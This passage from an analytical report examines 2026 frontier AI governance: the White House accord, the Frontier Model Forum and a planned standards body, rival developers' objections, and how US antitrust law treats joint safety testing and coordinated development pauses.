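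The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and its text says only that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

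The administration added deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported that the six companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But they do not specify how good an auditor must be, so a company could meet the first deadline with a lenient auditor.

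Seventeen days before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the White House can't take credit for that promise. It may have had more influence on Meta and Nvidia, since Zuckerberg and Huang had both resisted coordinated rules but signed when the president asked. No industry body had brought them into an agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic on outside audits. This is good evidence that a government can bring companies into an agreement when their competitors can't, although it must have helped that signing required little of them. If Meta and Nvidia give capable auditors real access by the deadline, the accord will have changed their practices as well as their public position.

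The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could become another forum, with a different membership from the Frontier Model Forum's. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

### What the existing Forum contributed

If membership of the Forum had decided who cooperated in 2026, its six members should have taken similar positions.

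| Company | In the Forum | Reaction to proposals for common rules | Planning SAFA | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Made the July proposal | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Supported Hassabis's proposal | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No prominent statement | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Opposed | No | Yes |
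| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Supported | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Opposed | No | Yes |

Both Forum members and non-members were divided. All three companies planning SAFA belong to the Forum, but they are also the three whose leaders had published detailed proposals for regulation, and two of them had just had trouble releasing models because of the government. Their position at the frontier and their exposure to the government explain their collaboration at least as well as their Forum membership does.

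Trust built in the Forum may still have made the talks quicker. The companies went from a public proposal to discussing candidates for chief executive in about ten weeks, while the Forum's agreement on confidential information took twenty months. People who had spent three years negotiating with each other's lawyers would know which terms a rival was likely to refuse. But competitors can set up a body quickly without an existing one, as the Forum's own founders seem to have done in 2023. Hassabis also briefed the other leaders himself, and several of them have known each other for many years. Nobody involved appears to have said publicly that the Forum made the talks easier.

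The opposite claim is that the companies wanted a new body because the Forum had proved too weak. The Forum has no inspectors, and its budget is far too small for large-scale testing. 李 supports this claim by describing SAFA as a body meant to have more power to carry out its decisions and to take part directly in testing. But the companies have not announced any penalties that SAFA could impose, either. If weakness had been their main complaint, they would have had good reason to decide on penalties early.

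A simpler reason may be that the Forum's members disagree. Their representatives sit on its board, and Meta opposes the kind of coordination that the other three want. Starting again with three willing companies could be easier than persuading all six. A separate organisation led by well-known public figures would also look less like an industry group to Congress. These motives are guesses, but they fit the membership and the list of candidates.

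The Forum's most useful contribution to SAFA may be written work. It has already published on reporting incidents and on what a safety framework should contain, both of which SAFA is meant to cover. In June, ANSI (2026), which accredits American standards organisations, also quoted the Forum's director in support of a planned national standard for managing frontier risks. SAFA could adopt these texts and spend its time on checking compliance, which the Forum has never done.

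Someone who had worked with the Forum was less hopeful, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the problem. There is some evidence for this. The same few companies may belong to the Forum, SAFA and the accord's regular meetings by the end of 2026, and none of the three has yet announced a penalty for a company that ignores its commitments.

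On balance, outside pressure explains the timing of the 2026 plans much better than the Forum does. Three years of meetings had produced no plans for accredited auditors or a common testing body, and these emerged only after a few months of government restrictions and one serious accident. The Forum may have made the response faster or better informed, but this is hard to test because there is no group of equally exposed developers without a forum to compare it with.

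### Pressure from Congress and the states

Companies still faced the threat of regulation in late October, when Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act. Like the accord, the act would cover internal risk management, company governance and independent evaluation. The main difference is that a law could make these duties compulsory for companies that never signed the accord. The bill on competition law and AI security, by contrast, would make it safer for companies to cooperate voluntarily.

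Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both houses of the next Congress in November, but a new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The administration's AI task force is due to report on risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

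States have moved faster. Illinois has passed a law that requires safety audits, and in October California created a process for approving AI auditors. These laws give developers a reason to want a body like SAFA. If states approved auditors on different terms, a company might face several overlapping inspections. With a body like SAFA, states might instead accept a single accreditation they trusted.

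The next few months could be a better test of the two explanations than the summer was. If the three companies still open SAFA with real powers when Congress has done nothing and no further accident has occurred, they will have shown that they value common rules even when nobody is forcing them. If the plan stalls as legislation becomes less likely, it was probably a response to the threat of legislation.

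## Excluded parties and competition law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned their standards authority as a group of three. Members of a small group of rivals can agree quickly because few of them can refuse, and they can speak frankly because few people hear them. But outsiders may have to follow rules they did not help write. Market leaders may also break competition law when a few of them agree on how to run their businesses.

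Confidentiality quickly gets harder to maintain as a body grows. Suppose each member has a 1% chance a year of leaking a confidential warning. A body with six members, the size of the Frontier Model Forum, has about a 6% chance of at least one leak a year. With 128 members, the size of the Partnership on AI at the end of 2024, the chance is about 72%. But a wide forum's rules may be more legitimate, because the people a technology could hurt had a say in them.

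### What civil society members change

Campaigners can tell a company about harms its engineers overlooked and refuse to endorse a weak rule, but neither gives them power over a company that doesn't need their approval.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in an open letter that the Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role there was shrinking. Access Now also wanted outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, which a body that included companies selling facial recognition was unlikely to call for.

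Four months earlier, three of the Partnership's founding companies had pulled back from facial recognition. Within one week in June 2020, IBM left the general market for it, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell its own to American police until there was a federal law on it. They acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, after years of campaigning and research on the technology's errors. The Partnership may have helped some of the campaigners' and researchers' arguments reach executives, but public anger explains the timing much better. Access Now's letter is only one member's account, and most other partners stayed.

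*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a wider review published in 2020 by the non-profit MSI Integrity, came to a similar conclusion. MSI Integrity had spent ten years studying multi-stakeholder initiatives and trying to improve them. It examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, in fields from forestry to internet privacy, and compared how they were governed, how they monitored members and what they offered to people whom members had harmed. Only 13% had representatives of affected people on their governing bodies. MSI Integrity found little evidence that the initiatives protected people from abuse, and judged them unfit to detect it or hold companies to account, but thought they could build trust and start useful conversations.

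MSI Integrity mainly reviewed how the initiatives were designed, so its review can't show that they had no effect. But its conclusion is more convincing than a long-standing opponent's would be, because MSI Integrity had good reason to hope for a better result.

Some broad partnerships do little. At the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development, governments promoted partnerships of states, companies and campaign groups as a way to get results without new treaties. In *Public–Private Partnerships for Sustainable Development*, Pattberg, Biermann and colleagues (2012) built a database of 330 of these partnerships and compared what each had promised with what it had produced. About 38% had no measurable output, and another 26% did work that had no direct connection with their stated goals. Little more than a third did the kind of work they had announced.

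The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum would both pass this test, since they publish regularly on the subjects they were set up to address. The test is easy to pass, because a partnership can produce what it promised without changing what any company does.

### Cohere's charge

On September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a cartel. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to raise prices. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to a few market leaders writing them and deciding how fast the technology advances.

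Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US securities regulator gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them.

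Common rules can hurt small companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose meeting a testing standard costs $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $30 billion and 10% for one with sales of $300 million. The large company might welcome a standard that its smaller rival can't afford.

Hassabis's plan partly answers this objection, since its board would be mostly independent and a small company with a less capable model would pay nothing for testing. Sam Altman defended coordination as a way to ensure developers have enough time to work safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez has commercial interests too. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so Cohere would probably have to change more than Anthropic under strict common rules.

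Calling the companies a "cartel" goes further than the public evidence supports. Nobody has published an agreement among them on how fast to develop models. They have supported each other's statements and are planning a body to set standards. But Gomez's worry about who controls that body applies whether or not a cartel already exists. He wants governments to lead, in consultation with industry, and called Amodei's request for looser competition rules a red flag, as Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*.

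### Meta, open models and China

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but has repeatedly refused common rules, including the European code of practice. It could still sign the White House accord without contradicting itself, because each signatory monitors its own models and hires its own auditor, and none agrees to a common pace of development.

Mark Zuckerberg's principle that each company should be responsible for its own products works well when a company pays for the harm it causes, but less well for a catastrophe whose losses would fall mostly on others. Meta's position would be stronger if the company also supported strict liability or a regulator.

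Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more specific problem with proposals for a joint pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, would require developers to restrict access to models already in use if a similar model turned out to be dangerous. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so participants would also be asked not to release frontier models openly. An open-weight developer could join only by giving up its way of doing business at the frontier.

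Some of the Forum's own members defend open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of July 24, 2026, supporting open-weight models. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter argues that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, since attackers can break into or misuse them.

Chinese developers are further outside, because the Forum's members use its confidential exchange partly to stop them from copying American models. Competition from China is also the most serious practical objection to an American pause. President Trump argues that slowing down would let China get ahead, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett considered this worry overblown because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and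 Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier language models. The last reason is weaker now. The first still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but not for the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei has in mind.

### Why the law distrusts competitors who meet

American competition law, known as antitrust law, starts with the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

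Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' intentions or whether anyone was harmed. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A company has a fair chance of defending a useful project under the rule of reason, but very little chance if a court treats the project as illegal *per se*.

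The law is strict partly because meetings of competitors have often led to agreements that hurt customers. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews decades of research on cartels. In several samples of American cases, trade associations took part in between a quarter and a half of the cartels. Cheating destroyed fewer cartels than one might expect. Cartels had more trouble dealing with new competitors and adjusting their agreements when the market changed. Those that lasted tended to have an organisation that could renegotiate terms, monitor members and keep newcomers out.

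American sugar refiners showed how competitors can collude without agreeing on prices. From 1928 to 1936 they met regularly in a trade association, the Sugar Institute, whose rules standardised the terms of sale and required members to announce their prices openly. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) describes how this made secret discounts easy to detect. Members could raise their suspicions at a meeting, where others could correct a misunderstanding before it started a price war. The Supreme Court ruled against the institute's main practices in 1936.

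Most industries have a trade association, so finding one in a cartel doesn't prove that it caused the cartel. The samples also include only cartels that the authorities caught. Still, the record suggests that meetings can help rivals cooperate when they all profit from it. The sugar refiners used clear rules, early detection and a place to settle disputes. Developers who wanted to keep to a slow pace would need the same things, so an official who looks only at how a body operates may have trouble telling a safety agreement from a cartel.

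### Which kinds of safety work are risky

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead, a lawyer, considers how a court would treat each way developers might cooperate. He thinks a court would allow most of them.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Rule of reason; little risk for models already on sale | Testers of an unreleased model learn a rival's product plans |
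| Sharing information on incidents and safety methods | Rule of reason; little risk if it stays technical | Exchanging release dates, prices or customer data |
| Writing technical standards | Rule of reason, with some protection in existing law | Companies use the standard to restrict sales or share out the market |
| Dividing the work | Lawful for research tasks | One company takes business customers and the other takes consumers |
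| Funding safety together | Lawful in itself | Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models to pay for the work |
| Pausing together | May be illegal outright | The agreement to pause |

The risk of an antitrust lawsuit can deter a company even from projects that would probably be lawful. Besides the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states and private plaintiffs can sue under antitrust law, and a private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the actual damage. Suppose a joint testing project is worth $5 million to a company, and its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing a private lawsuit over it. If the damage came to $200 million, the company would owe $600 million. The expected cost of the lawsuit would then be $12 million, more than the project is worth, so the company would stay out.

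*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that this kind of caution may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 but not their unreleased ones. That is possible, but both companies also had plenty of commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

### An agreement to pause

To a lawyer, a joint pause in AI development looks similar to two bakeries agreeing to bake less bread, which makes customers pay more for it. In a pause, competitors agree to hold back products that customers would otherwise have got sooner. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a pause perhaps the most valuable form of safety cooperation and the most likely to be illegal.

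Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, a pause starts only when a test finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model. The developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It tells its competitors, who stop work on their own similar models and hold back related research. The companies resume once the danger has been analysed and adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on what obliges the companies to pause.

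| Version | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise each other to pause, with penalties | High; a court may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs with the same auditor, whose finding stops all of them | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's product |
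| Law | A statute orders the pause | None from antitrust law |

Alaga and Schuett recommended that the Frontier Model Forum require its members to commit to pausing. They suggested that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but said they were not experts on the subject. The Forum has not adopted the idea, and each member still decides for itself when to delay a release.

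Using an intermediary may protect AI developers from antitrust claims less than they hoped. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had given private data to the same pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were doing the same and largely followed the software's advice. In 2025 another appeals court, whose territory includes California, had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas. Both cases concerned room prices, but a shared auditor would also collect private information from competitors and tell them what to do.

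An agreement between competitors may breach competition law even if they made it for safety reasons. In the 1970s an engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, reasoning that Congress had decided that competition produces better results and that an industry could not exempt itself.

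Companies could answer that a catastrophe would leave no market to compete in. In a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court accepted that some products can't exist unless competitors agree on rules, and applied the rule of reason. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would make this kind of argument plausible for developers. But it would take years of litigation to find out whether a court agreed, and a company's lawyers would have to recommend that course.

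The legal problem gets worse as the pause gets more reliable. Commitments, notices to competitors, verification and penalties make it more likely that everyone stops, but Felstead points out that each is also evidence of an agreement. A promise vague enough to avoid legal scrutiny would probably not reassure competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model suggests a partial way around this, because its companies never sign anything and only react to each other's speed. Courts have generally not treated such mutual adjustment as a conspiracy without an agreement. Developers that each admitted evaluators, published the results and set their own pace might therefore achieve some restraint lawfully. They could not meet to fix a starting date, though, which in the model is often what they need most.

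Even public statements now carry some risk. On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs rely on Amodei's essay, the replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day, and the employees' letter of July. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone, but they object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

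The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of one. But within a week the lawsuit turned joint statements, the easiest form of cooperation, into court exhibits. Lawyers at every developer will probably review the next joint letter more carefully.

### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from legal action if they stay within set limits. The easiest one to create would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. The two agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research if at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December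 2024. Felstead doubts that the old limits would have helped frontier developers much, but he thinks a new version could name safety research.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the agencies were working on new guidelines by July 2026. A company planning a particular project can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would be likely to challenge the project. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and a later administration could take a different position.

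Congress could give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already requires courts to use the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and standards work. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, this would cut the expected cost of the testing project from $12 million to $4 million, and the company would go ahead. The act does not cover agreements to restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

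Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from competition law when they exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy organisation, has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance relating to the risks of frontier models. Under the draft, the government could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition. Felstead supports the idea. The exemption suits the Forum's confidential exchange well, but it seems much less likely to protect a promise to delay a product.

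A law that ordered developers to pause when a model crossed a set threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other. It would also bind Meta, Cohere and every other developer selling in the United States, whether or not they belonged to an industry forum.

### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between developers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought no exemption was necessary, according to Infocom. He had just told reporters that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Calling an exemption essential would have raised doubts about whether those talks were legal.

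The two men may also have meant different things. Lehane compared the companies' work to airlines helping each other with safety, which usually involves sharing information about hazards and doesn't include agreements to delay each other's new planes. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the speed of progress.

Antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, saw no need to change the law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

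The Justice Department was more open to offering guidance. On September 17 Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said the government was considering updating its guidelines on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, quoted him as saying that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Anthropic had asked for clearer rules in 2024, but in a submission to a different part of the government. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

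Independent lawyers mostly favoured guidance too. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted advice from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. Another argued that agencies have neither the expertise nor the authority to trade off competition against safety. The Chamber chose the panel's members, who were anonymous, so their answers don't measure opinion in the profession, but they match what officials of both parties had said.

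Some critics doubt that the companies need help. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Congress had seemed more willing to grant one earlier in the year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. No such exemption appears to have become law.

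Existing law already allows most of what AI bodies do today, including joint tests, warnings about jailbreaks and common rating scales, so guidance would probably be enough for these activities. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing safe harbours would only partly protect a binding agreement on the speed of development. Companies that blame antitrust law for their lack of cooperation could test that claim by asking the Justice Department to review one narrow project, such as testing each other's models before release. If the department approved the project and the companies still did nothing, competition law was not the main obstacle.
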